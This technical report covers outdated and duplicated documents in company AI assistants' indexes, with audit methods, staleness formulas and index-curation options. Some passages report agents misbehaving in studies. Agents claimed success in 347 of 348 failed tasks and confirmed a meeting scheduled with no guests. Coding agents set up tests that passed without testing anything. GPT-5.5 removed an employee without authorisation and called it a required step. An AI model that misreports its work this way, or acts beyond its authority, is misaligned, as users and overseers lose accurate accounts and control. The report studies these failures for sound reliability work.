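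Evidence from real deployments is thin. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent at a financial institution that handled "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that such firms must make on applicants. The compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score, but a person had to approve the new text before the agent could retrieve it. Until then, the agent kept applying the old rule and asked people for verification they no longer needed. The auditors recorded a control gap. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it confirms that the failure occurs outside the laboratory, and that it can occur in a firm with a careful approval process.

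### Newer models and agents

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and results for the much stronger models released since then are mixed. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a workplace that keeps superseded messages and reports beside their corrections. On questions where the records disagreed, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 36.3% correctly with ten retrieved records and 55.2% with fifty. Since more records helped, some of its errors evidently occurred because the search had missed the correction.

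Mehtiyev and colleagues ran the most direct test of recent agents, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They took three real outdated instructions from open-source projects. Each came from a file that tells coding agents how to work on the project, similar to a page in a company's internal wiki. The agents had to fix small bugs with the instruction left as it was, corrected, or removed.

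The models followed an outdated instruction more often when the task needed it. They ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and used an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. In 84 runs, they never went to an outdated code location, because none of the bugs in those runs required it. An old page can therefore sit in an index for years and do no harm until someone asks the question it covers. In 12 of 20 runs, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the bug report had named the current one.

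The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent used an outdated path, it then found the right one, usually within a couple of steps. But agents mentioned the problem in their final message in only 21 of those runs, and none corrected the file or suggested correcting it, though fixing it was not part of the task. An organisation that relies on its agents to report outdated documents will miss most of them.

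That recovery rate probably doesn't extend to refunds, because an agent that follows an outdated refund rule can complete the payment without seeing an error. When a folder is missing, the agent gets an error, or at least an empty result, and can look elsewhere. Even in the software tests, the agents sometimes got no warning. The old test command ran no tests, but the agents had set it up in a way that reported success anyway, and in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs the first check of the repair didn't test anything.

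*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents using software that, much like the retailer's refund tool, accepts outdated requests without returning an error. The outdated information came from the agents' memory of their own earlier actions, not from company documents. In one example, a calendar service had renamed its "attendees" field "guests". The agent could see the new name but used the old one from memory. The calendar saved the meeting without any participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

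Outdated information was also worse than none in a test of six newer models, where agents had to carry out tasks with a tool instead of answering questions. When the tool's documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with up-to-date experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience still failed most tasks, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failures.

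*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), however, found that agents often fail to follow a standing policy during long tasks. A plausible message that arrives mid-task can override the policy, even when its sender has no authority to do so. Some agents carry out the check that a rule requires and then act against the result. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed an employee from company systems without authorisation and described this as completing a required step. An agent that usually follows documents in question-and-answer tests may therefore still break the current policy, even when it has been given that policy.

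### From a rate to a number of errors

These rates apply only when the outdated text is in the prompt. To estimate how many wrong answers an assistant gives, a company also needs to know how often that happens.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions concern a rule that has changed. The search returns only the old version for 20 of them, both versions for 20, and only the new version for 10. At Llama 70B's rates from the Wikipedia test, the first group would produce about 16 wrong answers (81% of 20) and the second about 3 (15% of 20), for a total of about 19. This total excludes the few errors that occur even with the right passage.

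This assistant would answer about 98% of a random sample of questions correctly, but it would be wrong on 38% of questions about rules that had changed. Including the current version in the prompt for the first 20 questions would reduce their errors from 16 to about 3, even if no old documents were removed. The 50 questions and their division into groups are invented, so a company would need to measure its own numbers for both, starting with how many of its documents are out of date.

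## Measuring how much of a document store is out of date or duplicated

To estimate an AI assistant's errors, a company needs to know what share of the assistant's documents are out of date. A company that has never counted has to use published figures, which range from about 4% to almost 60%. These differ mainly because they are based on different measures, including managers' opinions, file dates, missed reviews and statements that no longer match the facts.

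### Surveys and scans of stored data

Veritas (2016), a vendor of data-management software, reported that 33% of stored data was redundant, obsolete or trivial (ROT), meaning it had no remaining business use, and that another 52% was "dark", meaning nobody knew its value. Both figures are widely repeated. They come from a survey of 2,550 senior IT decision makers in 22 countries, conducted by the research firm Vanson Bourne, so they are estimates by people who run storage systems and have little reason to know whether a document such as the returns policy is current.

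These figures are the managers' opinions, and they are imprecise. Dark data may be useful or useless, so by their estimates the ROT share could be anywhere from 33% to 85%. ROT also differs from staleness. A second copy of a current policy is redundant but still contains the right information. The retailer's 2023 returns policy is stale but isn't ROT, because the company may need it to settle a dispute about a purchase made in 2025.

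For its *Data Genomics Index* (2016), Veritas also analysed the metadata of tens of billions of files that its customers held in 2015. The files came from about 100 customers, according to iStart's trade-press article *Ancient data storage costs corporates cash*. Veritas found that 41% of the data had not been modified in the previous three years.

This is a better method than a survey, but a modification date shows only when someone last changed a file. Veritas (2016) called the files "untouched" in its press release, which suggests that nobody had used them either, but staff may read a policy every day without editing it. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many files are unused, let alone how many are out of date. If nobody edits the retailer's 2026 policy, this test will class it as stale in March 2029 even if it is still in force. The test would class the outdated help article as current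 if someone had fixed a typo in it last week.

Few of the scanned files were policies. Document files made up about 7% of the total, while developer files, the largest group, made up about 20%. Only 1.6% of files had no associated owner, which is relevant to an audit. But the owner in a file system is usually just a user account, and the person behind it may never have been responsible for the rule in the file.

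More recent figures also come from surveys and estimates, not direct measurement. Veritas (2019) surveyed 1,500 IT decision makers and data managers and again put dark data at over half. FutureCIO's *Most organisations report having dark data, report finds* (2026) covers a survey by the vendor Everpure and the analyst firm Omdia, in which 99% of organisations reported having dark data and 58% lacked basic visibility into their data. Crown Records Management's *How much can you actually save getting rid of redundant data?* (2025) estimates the cost of ROT, but the company describes its estimates as hypothetical. Veritas, Everpure and Crown all sell services for managing data. Their figures may be roughly right, but none shows how many policies are out of date.

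### A real policy library

Much better evidence comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans. Its national policies cover areas such as scheduling appointments and buying care from outside providers. *Veterans Health Care* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how VHA manages these policies. Almost 60% of 788 national policy documents were outdated in October 2015. By June 2017, VHA had cut the total to 595, of which 256 (43%) were outdated. Much of the reduction came from cancelling whole types of document, such as manuals and information letters. The number of directives and handbooks barely changed, partly because more of them kept reaching their review dates.

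"Outdated" here essentially means overdue for recertification, VHA's term for checking whether a policy still serves a purpose. Directives are due for recertification every five years. An overdue policy stays in force until VHA cancels or replaces it, so an assistant that quoted one would usually be giving the official rule. Most of the local officials GAO interviewed said they continued to follow such policies. The 43% therefore measures overdue reviews, and nobody checked how many of the overdue policies were wrong.

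VHA still publishes its directives with their recertification dates, so anyone can repeat the count. VHA's *Directives* lists 403, the newest dated 30 September 2025. On that day, 131 (33%) were overdue for recertification. The oldest, on restructuring programmes and changing inpatient beds, had been due in April 2009. The directive on pain management dated from 2009 and had been due in 2014, and the one on records management was almost two years late. The drop from 43% in 2017 is hard to interpret because the earlier count included handbooks and other documents.

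These counts also miss the documents that are probably in the worst state. VHA's offices were issuing policy through memos, which had no review dates and were usually not withdrawn. GAO could not count them because VHA had no central collection. Some local officials complained that related memos contradicted each other. One medical centre wanted to use a particular outside provider option for radiation treatment to avoid delays, but a memo more than a year old, which nobody had withdrawn, told it to use another.

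*Outdated Mental Health Policies Should be Published Expeditiously*, a report from the VA's inspector general, describes two mental health handbooks that were almost 10 and 5 years overdue for recertification. The Veterans Health Administration had issued memos instead of recertifying them. Directives issued in 2023 have since replaced both handbooks. A company that counts only its official policies would miss similar memos, although its assistant may well be able to retrieve them.

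### Documentation checked against the facts

Software projects have an automatic way to check a document against what it describes, which most policy libraries lack. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) examined the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A program collected the names of functions, variables and other code elements from each project's introductory file and wiki pages. It then searched for each name in two versions of the code, the one from when the document was last updated and the current one. If the name was in the earlier version but not the current one, the program marked the reference as outdated.

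The analysis finished for 991 projects, and 265 of them (27%) had at least one outdated reference. That is 29% of the 918 projects whose documentation mentioned any code the program could match. The same scan marked 19% of documents and 3.9% of references as outdated. The share of documents is higher because a single outdated line is enough to make a document count, even if the rest is correct. A company that quotes a percentage therefore needs to specify whether it counted departments, documents or individual rules.

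The outdated references had been wrong for an average of 4.7 years. Fewer of Google's own projects contained outdated references (5.4% of those the program could check), perhaps because they tend to be smaller. The average outdated reference in these projects was still 4.2 years old.

The program can't detect a rule that changed while its name stayed the same, so a similar tool would miss the retailer's change from 60 to 30 days. It also raises false alarms. The researchers reported outdated references to 15 Google projects in which they had manually confirmed at least one. Of the eight projects that replied, four agreed and four said the documentation was still right. In one of those last four, the developers had removed a setting from the code, but some users still needed the instruction.

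Company policies may be more or less out of date than the documentation in this study. A policy has an official owner more often than a volunteer project's wiki does. But code usually fails when someone uses a name that no longer exists, while an old refund rule produces no such error. The study is good evidence that people leave wrong statements in documentation for years, even in widely used projects, but it doesn't give a percentage that a retailer or a bank could apply to its own documents.

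### Counting duplicates

Exact copies are easy to count because a program can convert each file's contents into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical contents and almost certainly different for anything else. *A Study of Practical Deduplication* (Meyer and Bolosky, 2011) used this method on data collected from 857 desktop computers at Microsoft over four weeks. Removing whole-file copies saved about three quarters as much space as the most aggressive method tested, which also looked for matching blocks inside otherwise different files.

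The result measures disk space, so one large file can count for more than thousands of memos. The sample is also unusual, because the 857 computers belonged to the minority of employees who agreed to take part. Meyer recalled in an interview, *A Study in Practical Deduplication* (Meyer, Bolosky and Farrow, 2023), that he had picked 10,000 employees at random and emailed them to ask them to install the scanner. Many of those who agreed were programmers, and much of what their computers had in common was probably software.

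A hash can't find near-duplicates, which matter more to an assistant. Changing "60" to "30" gives a file a different hash, so the retailer's two policies wouldn't match even if the rest of their text were identical. The help article wouldn't match either because it restates the 2023 policy in other words. Hashing the whole index is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and gives a minimum figure for duplication. Estimating the number of near-duplicates requires reading a sample of the documents.

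### How quickly rules go out of date

An audit measures the share of stale documents on one day. To predict how that share will change, a company needs to know how long its rules last. A well-documented case comes from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022. The guidelines were "living", meaning that staff searched for new evidence every week and changed individual recommendations as needed. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it.

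A simple model turns a median life into an estimate of staleness. Suppose that every rule is equally likely to lapse on any given day, whatever its age, and that half have lapsed after *h* days. If someone reviews each rule every *T* days and corrects any that have lapsed, the average stale share between reviews is:

S = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), where λ = ln 2 / h

The fraction being subtracted is the average share of rules still valid over the review period. If *h* is 739 days and rules are reviewed every three years, 64% have lapsed by the next review, and the average lapsed share is about 37%. With yearly reviews, 29% have lapsed by the next review, and the average is about 15%. If reviews are spread evenly through the year, the lapsed share will stay roughly at the average. If they all happen in January, it will be close to zero in February and near its maximum in December.

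The table applies the formula to other lifespans. The shortest is the median for COVID-19 drug recommendations. The longest is for ordinary NICE guidelines and comes from earlier research that McFarlane and colleagues cite.

| Median life of a rule | Review every three years | Yearly review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 days | 60% stale | 30% stale | 9% stale |
| 739 days | 37% stale | 15% stale | 4% stale |
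| 5 years | 18% stale | 7% stale | 2% stale |

*Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2013) reports that guideline programmes generally endorse reviewing recommendations every three years, though little research supports that interval. It may suit a dress code, but it looks far too long for prices or for anything that changes as quickly as medical advice during a pandemic.

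The 739 days is unusually short because NICE wrote the recommendations about a new disease while research on it was appearing quickly. Of the 954 updates and withdrawals, 163 were minor changes such as new links or clearer wording, and some of the "major" ones also left the advice unchanged. A recommendation whose wording was improved after 100 days counts as having lasted only 100 days, although an assistant quoting the old version would still have given the right answer.

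The recommendations didn't lapse at a steady rate either. A quarter had ended after 332 days, half after 739 and three quarters after 781. Under the simple model, reaching three quarters would have taken 1,478 days. Instead, a quarter of them ended within 42 days, which suggests that NICE withdrew recommendations in batches, perhaps as the emergency arrangements of early 2020 came to an end. A merger or a new law may likewise make many company rules obsolete in one week.

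Using the actual quartiles instead of the model gives a much wider range. Between day 332 and day 739, for example, the share that had ended was at least 25% and below 50%. Applying limits like these to each period gives an average stale share of 33 to 58% for reviews every three years, and 2 to 27% for yearly reviews. The model's estimates of 37% and 15% fall within those ranges, but they are not precise predictions even for NICE.

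The formula also assumes that a correction appears as soon as a review finds a problem. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update after deciding that one was needed, which would raise the share of stale rules under yearly reviews from 15% to about 17%. VHA took an average of 317 days to approve national policies in the 2016 fiscal year. With that delay, yearly reviews would leave about 32% of rules stale if the old text stayed in the index until the new text was approved. A company with slow approvals may gain more from speeding them up than from reviewing more often.

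### Auditing the company's own documents

None of these figures can replace a count of the company's own documents, but a random sample of a few hundred gives a usable answer for most collections.

1. List everything the assistant can retrieve, using the index and not the official policy register. The index includes the memos, old help pages and forgotten uploads that a register leaves out, and it may hold text that someone has already deleted from the intranet.
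2. Draw documents from the list at random. Asking departments to nominate some will produce the ones they are proud of.
3. Ask each document's owner whether someone who followed it today would be following the rule in force, and have them point to the evidence, such as the system of record. The possible answers should include "partly" and "only for some people". The retailer's regional clause is current for the customers it covers.
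4. Have a second person judge some of the same documents without seeing the first answers.
5. Report the stale share with its margin of error, and report the documents that nobody could judge as a separate figure.

The auditor needs to judge a long document in parts, because some clauses may have lapsed while others still apply, as in the construction contract. The auditor can pick one passage at random from each sampled document or draw passages directly from the index. Drawing from the index gives long documents more weight, which is usually appropriate because they fill more of it.

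Step 5 needs one formula. If a share *p* of *n* sampled documents is stale, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 80 of 400 sampled documents are stale, the estimate is 20%, plus or minus 4 points. A sample of 100 would give a margin of 8 points, and a margin of 2 points would take a sample of 1,600. Margins calculated this way are unreliable when very few documents are stale. If a sample of 60 contains no stale documents, the true share could still be as high as about 5%.

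Small collections need smaller samples for the same precision. Martínez García and colleagues planned a similar audit of 249 recommendations in Spanish clinical guidelines. In a pilot, they checked 52 and found that 8 (15.4%) needed an update, with a margin of error of about 10 points. They calculated that they would need to check 112 recommendations for a margin of 5 points. A very large collection would require a sample of about 200 for the same margin.

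Documents that nobody can judge should stay in the total. Suppose that 80 of the 400 documents are stale, 280 are current and 40 have no owner who can tell. Dropping the 40 would give a stale share of 22%, but that assumes they are stale at the same rate as the rest, and neglected documents are more likely to be out of date. A range of 20% to 30%, before adding the margin of error, is more honest because it covers every case from none of the 40 being stale to all of them.

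The sampling margin doesn't cover mistakes by the judges. Owners may call a document current because they wrote it, or because admitting otherwise means more work. In the Spanish plan, two clinical experts and one specialist in guideline methods judge each recommendation and settle disagreements by consensus. The researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

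κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two judges each call 20% of documents stale, they would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.69, which is "substantial" on the Spanish researchers' scale. The raw 90% looks better because most documents are current and easy to agree on.

Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Tan and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.92 (a slightly different version of the measure) when they checked 50 code references themselves, yet half of the projects that replied to their reports disagreed. Outside auditors are useful as a second opinion, but the judges need to include someone who knows how the rule works in practice.

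The auditor can use the same sample to measure near-duplicates. For each sampled document, the auditor searches the index for others that state the same rule and records whether they agree. A rule with five copies is about five times as likely to appear in the sample as a rule with one, so the result estimates the share of documents that have near-duplicates, not the share of rules. This is still useful for evaluating an assistant, because its search also has more chances to find a rule with five copies.

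A second audit can show whether the document store is improving, but only if the change is larger than the margin of error. If the stale share falls from 20% to 15% between two separate samples of 400 documents, the margin of error on the difference is just over 5 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Weighting documents by how often the assistant retrieves them

The company also needs to know what share of retrievals return stale text, because a stale document does harm only if the assistant retrieves it, and one bad page on refunds may turn up every day. It can get this share from the assistant's logs if they record which documents each search returned.

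In an invented example, an index has 1,000 documents, and 200 of them account for 80% of retrievals. The audit finds that 6% of these busy documents are stale, compared with 30% of the other 800. The exposure is:

0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 30% = 4.8% + 6.0% = 10.8%

An unweighted audit of the same index would correctly put the share of stale documents at 25%, but they make up less than half that share of what reaches the model. Weighting can also raise the figure. If 30% of the busy documents and 6% of the rest were stale, the exposure would be 25.2%, although fewer than 11% of all documents would be stale.

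For this calculation, it is better to audit the two groups separately, because a single random sample might include too few of the busy documents. Checking all 200 busy documents and a random 200 of the other 800 would give the 10.8% a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. This assumes that documents within a group are retrieved about equally often, which is rarely true. Even among the busy documents, a handful of pages may account for most of the traffic. Drawing 400 retrievals at random from the log avoids this problem, because a page that is retrieved often can appear in the sample several times. The judge then decides whether each passage was in force on the day the assistant retrieved it.

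The log contains only the questions people have asked so far, so documents that are about to matter a great deal may get little weight just after a policy change or before the first Christmas rush. Documents that could lead an agent to pay out money or grant access deserve a full check even if they rarely come up, because an average can hide a single serious mistake.

Exposure is measured per passage, but most prompts contain several passages. If each prompt has three and 10.8% of all passages are stale, 29% of prompts contain at least one stale passage, assuming stale passages occur independently. The share could be as low as 11% if every affected prompt contains three stale passages, or as high as 32% if each contains only one.

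The low figure isn't necessarily better. Three stale copies of the same rule may leave no room in the prompt for the current one, as happened with the retailer's refund, and models make far more errors when the current rule is missing. An auditor who samples from the log should therefore record whether the current rule was in the same prompt as each stale passage.

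## Choosing which documents the assistant may retrieve

An audit shows how much of the text that reaches the model is out of date. A company can reduce that share if, instead of indexing everything, it leaves out documents that staff know are wrong or admits only documents that someone has approved.

| Policy | Coverage lost | Labour | Typical failure | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index everything | None on paper, but old copies can crowd out current rules | Little before launch, more after each error | The assistant uses an old rule that nobody knew was there | Finding documents for a person to read |
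| Exclude known bad content | Usually little | Continuous, as people find bad documents | The assistant uses a bad document that nobody has reported | Answering routine questions |
| Admit only approved documents | Large at first | Heavy, because someone must check each document and check it again later | The rule is missing, or has lapsed since its approval | Taking actions |

A document can be in the index and never reach the model, and indexing more documents can make this more likely. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) describes a search test with 143 questions and 2,489 passages. With the same questions and embedding model, the search found the right passage far less often when it no longer had a small, curated set to choose from. IBM also warns that large, messy collections produce many irrelevant results, and recommends checking documents for errors, age and conflicts before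 indexing them.

Excluding bad content works only on documents that someone has noticed. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes such a control for SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing company documents. An administrator can hide a whole site from company-wide search and from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft designed this for sites that too many people can open. It is poorly suited to outdated rules, because hiding the retailer's returns site would hide the 2026 policy along with the 2023 one. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach Copilot. Copilot could also still use files on a hidden site if the user had opened them recently, but Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap.

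If a company lets the assistant retrieve only approved documents, the assistant can't use a forgotten memo unless someone approves it. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an approved list of up to 100 sites. Even with this list, Copilot can draw on a user's own files, chats and emails, and on files that colleagues have shared with them. An employee who saved the 2023 returns policy two years ago could still get the 60-day answer.

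Microsoft is withdrawing Restricted SharePoint Search. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), new customers could not turn it on after 31 July 2026, and it stops working on 31 January 2027. Microsoft suggests hiding individual sites instead, but will not transfer the settings. A company that makes this switch may not realise that Copilot will then be able to use any site the company has not hidden, including sites it has overlooked, as long as the user has permission to open them.

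Approving only the most frequently retrieved documents reduces the review work. In the invented index from the audit, 200 of the 1,000 documents accounted for 80% of retrievals. At 20 minutes per review, checking all 1,000 would take 333 hours, while checking those 200 would take 67. If the assistant could retrieve only those 200, a person would have to answer questions that depend on the other 800.

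For routine questions from employees, excluding known bad content is usually a reasonable compromise, because a wrong answer is fairly easy to correct. An agent that pays out money should use only approved documents. If it can't find a rule, it can pass the case to an employee, which takes a few minutes, whereas a wrong payment may be hard to recover. Such an agent also needs far fewer documents. The retailer's refund agent needs only the 2026 policy and the regional clause, so the company could run a broad index for employees' questions and a narrow one for refunds. An assistant that answers customers may also need to be limited to approved documents, since a wrong answer alone cost Air Canada money.

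A narrow index helps only if the agent stops when it finds no rule. *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that an agent whose search fails continue with the model's general knowledge and communicate its uncertainty. That is sensible for general questions, but a refund agent would be guessing at a rule the model has never seen. The guidance is sounder in telling developers to fetch prices, stock levels and system status from the authoritative source when the agent needs them. IBM advises against using RAG to enforce policy at all.

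### Owners and authoritative copies

Someone has to decide which documents to approve, so each subject needs an owner, not just each file. Suppose the retailer's returns department wrote the policy, the web team wrote the help article and the sales team negotiated the regional contract. Each team can maintain its own file while the three files disagree. An owner for refunds would be responsible for every document that mentions a refund window, whoever wrote it.

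The owner searches the index for those documents and decides what to do with each. At the retailer, the 2026 policy becomes the authoritative copy. The regional clause stays, labeled with its region. The web team corrects the help article, and the 2023 policy goes into the archive. An IT administrator could make these changes but probably couldn't decide which ones to make. Green (2026), in *File-level archiving comes to Microsoft 365 Archive (public preview)*, similarly notes that administrators often had to decide whether to archive a whole site without knowing much about the work on it.

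Administrators can mark sources as authoritative, but only as precisely as the software's settings allow. Microsoft lets them mark up to 100 SharePoint sites, whose content then appears in Copilot Search with signals such as a "From your organization" label, though the change can take up to 72 hours. The mark applies to a whole site, so if the retailer keeps both returns policies on one site, both will count as authoritative.

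### Removing exact copies and near-duplicates

Exact copies are the easiest to remove. The company computes a hash of each document's extracted text, groups the documents with matching hashes and keeps one from each group. Hashing the files themselves would miss copies in different formats, such as a Word document and a PDF with the same words. The owner should still check where each copy applies before removing it, since two customers may have identical contracts.

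To find near-duplicates, software can compare short word sequences. Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences that two texts share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of sequences in each text. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the two returns policies contain these sentences:

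- 2023: "Customers may return any item within 60 days of purchase for a full refund."
- 2026: "Customers may return any item within 30 days of purchase for a full refund."

Each sentence has 14 words and therefore 12 three-word sequences. Three of the 12 contain the number, so the sentences share the other nine. Together they have 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 different sequences, and J = 9/15 = 0.6.

In a longer document, changing one number barely lowers J. If two 2,000-word policies differ only in one number and neither repeats a three-word sequence, they share 1,995 of 2,001 sequences and J is 0.997. A program that deletes one document from any pair with J above 0.9 could delete the current policy and keep the old one. The help article might contain the sentence "You have 60 days to send something back and get your money." That sentence gives the same rule as the 2023 sentence, but they share no three-word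 sequence, so J is 0.

A high similarity score is therefore a reason to show both documents to the owner, though related documents can also score low. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated company documents, deliberately includes near-duplicates that differ in their facts. Deleting one of each pair without reading them would lose the facts that appear only in the deleted document.

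Software can also remove copies after the search, just before it builds the prompt. AWS recommends this step, but according to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), standard frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex don't filter the retrieved passages by default. Removing copies makes room for other passages only if the software then adds the next ones in the ranking.

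### Four copies of the 60-day rule

Suppose the retailer finds two more copies of the 60-day rule in its index, one in a PDF of the 2023 policy in a training folder and one in a script for call-centre staff. It has also raised the number of passages in each prompt from three to five. When the customer asks about the kettle, four of the five passages come from the help article, the 2023 policy, the PDF and the script, and the fifth is the regional clause. The 2026 policy ranks sixth, so the model doesn't receive it even with the two extra passages.

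Removing the PDF because it is an exact copy moves the 2026 policy up to fifth place. The other four passages still allow 60 days, and experiments on repeated text suggest that this majority can affect the assistant's answer.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or other subject. When one table came from a government body and the other from a social media user, the models tended to favour the government's version. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured that version. The repetition shifted their preference by about 30 percentage points on average.

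The effect came mainly from the repeated text, not the number of people behind it. When the social media table appeared once and was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government. Telling the models not to let repetition influence their choice reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preference. The models had to pick an answer without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models may do better. Still, a retailer shouldn't rely on a prompt to counteract four copies of an old rule.

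Extra copies of a document affect answers much less when nothing contradicts them. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small open models 1,900 questions about fictional events. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% correctly with one relevant document and 72.1% with five copies of it. It answered 87.8% correctly with five documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post. In a test of 60 questions, *CUE-R* (2026) found that adding one exact copy changed whether the answer was correct in at most 6.7% of cases.

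These results are consistent if extra copies have little effect when no passage contradicts the answer but can change the answer when passages disagree. Reworded copies may have the same effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to paraphrases of the same evidence than to independent evidence. The help article could therefore make the assistant more likely to favor the 60-day rule, even though it shares almost no wording with the 2023 policy.

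The results from Ross and colleagues are also a reason to keep some documents that repeat a rule. A corrected help article, written in customers' own words, may help the assistant find and apply the 30-day rule, but someone has to update it whenever the policy changes.

### Keeping a document but removing it from the index

Companies often have to keep copies of policies long after the policies stop applying. US health privacy regulations, for example, require hospitals and insurers to keep their written privacy policies for six years after the policies were last in effect. US federal courts can also penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit.

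Record-keeping duties apply to the record itself, which the assistant rarely needs to search. ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, uses the term "disposition" for carrying out decisions to keep, destroy or transfer records. Removing a policy from the assistant's index does none of these if the original stays where it is. The company should also record what the index contained on each date, because a dispute about an old answer may depend on it.

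Hospitals separated current documents from outdated ones before they had AI assistants. According to *Clinical Guidelines, Trust Policies and Standard Operating Procedures (KoHA)*, a page from the English hospital trust NUH, staff generally remove out-of-date guidelines from the site, and anyone who wants an earlier version of a policy can make a freedom of information request. The page also directs readers to a clinician for anything missing. An assistant with a narrow index should likewise refer users to someone who can help when it lacks a document.

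Microsoft sells an archive that works in a similar way. It states that Copilot doesn't use archived content, while legal holds, retention rules and searches for legal evidence continue to work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *New Archiving Capability for Purview Data Lifecycle Management* (2026), an independent account, adds that other companies' AI tools can't reach archived files through their SharePoint connections either. The archive originally took only whole sites, but Microsoft's *File-level archiving* announces that customers can now archive single files. A company can therefore remove the 2023 policy from Copilot's index and keep the 2026 policy there. This doesn't work if staff wrote the new policy over the old one, because customers can't archive a file's earlier versions separately from the current one.

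Automatic archiving needs more care because inactive files aren't necessarily outdated. Microsoft's *Archive SharePoint files under retention* (2026) describes a new setting that archives inactive files, due for worldwide release by early November 2026. This setting could remove the 2026 returns policy from Copilot while the policy still applies.

Archiving a policy on the day its replacement takes effect may also be too early. If purchases made before 1 March keep the old terms, a customer who bought a kettle on 28 February can return it until 29 April, and the agent needs the 60-day rule until then.

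### How deleted text stays in use

An assistant may still retrieve a document after the company deletes or archives the original, because it can search a stored copy. AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* explains that a deleted file stays in the searchable store until the company next runs a sync, which compares the store with the original files. The company must run a sync after every change or set up software to do it.

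If a company deletes text only from the searchable store, the next sync may restore it unless someone also deletes it from the original storage, according to AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base*. A separate AWS setting, "Retain", keeps the indexed text even after the company deletes the whole data source.

Automatically deleting a file can leave its contents in the assistant's index, according to *Keeping a Knowledge Base Fresh Without Re-Embedding Everything*, a Barking Iguana blog post written with AI assistance. Amazon's storage service sends one kind of notification when a person deletes a file and another when a retention rule does. If the software that starts a sync responds only to the first kind, an expired policy can stay in the index until something else starts a sync.

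Some assistants also keep a cache of earlier results to reuse for similar questions. According to *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reusing a list of retrieved passages is safe as long as the documents don't change, but reusing a whole answer is not guaranteed to be safe. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compared several caches on web content and found stale-error rates of 3.3% to 14.9%. Company policies probably change less often than web pages, so their rates may be lower. Clearing the cache whenever a policy changes is simpler than estimating these rates.

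Information is harder to remove from agents with long-term memory because they write new text based on what they have seen. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), an agent's memory software wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Deleting an original message did not delete the memories based on it. The paper also reports that one memory product, mem0, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table.

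The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most such systems handle forgetting by letting less-used memories fade. The old text can still be retrieved, and a wrong refund rule that customers ask about every day would fade the least. An agent can also keep following a procedure it learned from an old document. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) lists learned procedures, summaries and cached outputs among the things that can remain after someone updates or removes their source.

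*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding everything the system derived from the deleted text, disabling it, clearing the caches and rebuilding the rest from approved sources. This is possible only if the software records which sources each summary or memory came from. The record-keeping also needs its own test, because an agent can complete a task correctly while a deleted fact still affects its answers. To run this test, the retailer could ask about a 45-day-old order in a new conversation, then ask again from the account of a customer whose earlier chats mentioned 60 days.

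### Evidence that a clean-up improves answers

No company seems to have published a before-and-after test of its assistant's answers. The marketing-data company Kantar has archived more than 40,000 SharePoint sites, nearly 100 terabytes, according to Green. Kantar reports lower storage costs and better data quality, but Green gives no measurement of Copilot's accuracy.

The closest experiment, reported in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), compared laboratory microscopy agents that used a full document store, a pruned one or none. A single agent with the pruned store scored highest, but an agent with no documents did about as well. Most documents, including some that described the tasks directly, had no strong link with success. These results are a poor guide to handling refunds, because a model can't work out a retailer's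 rules without a document.

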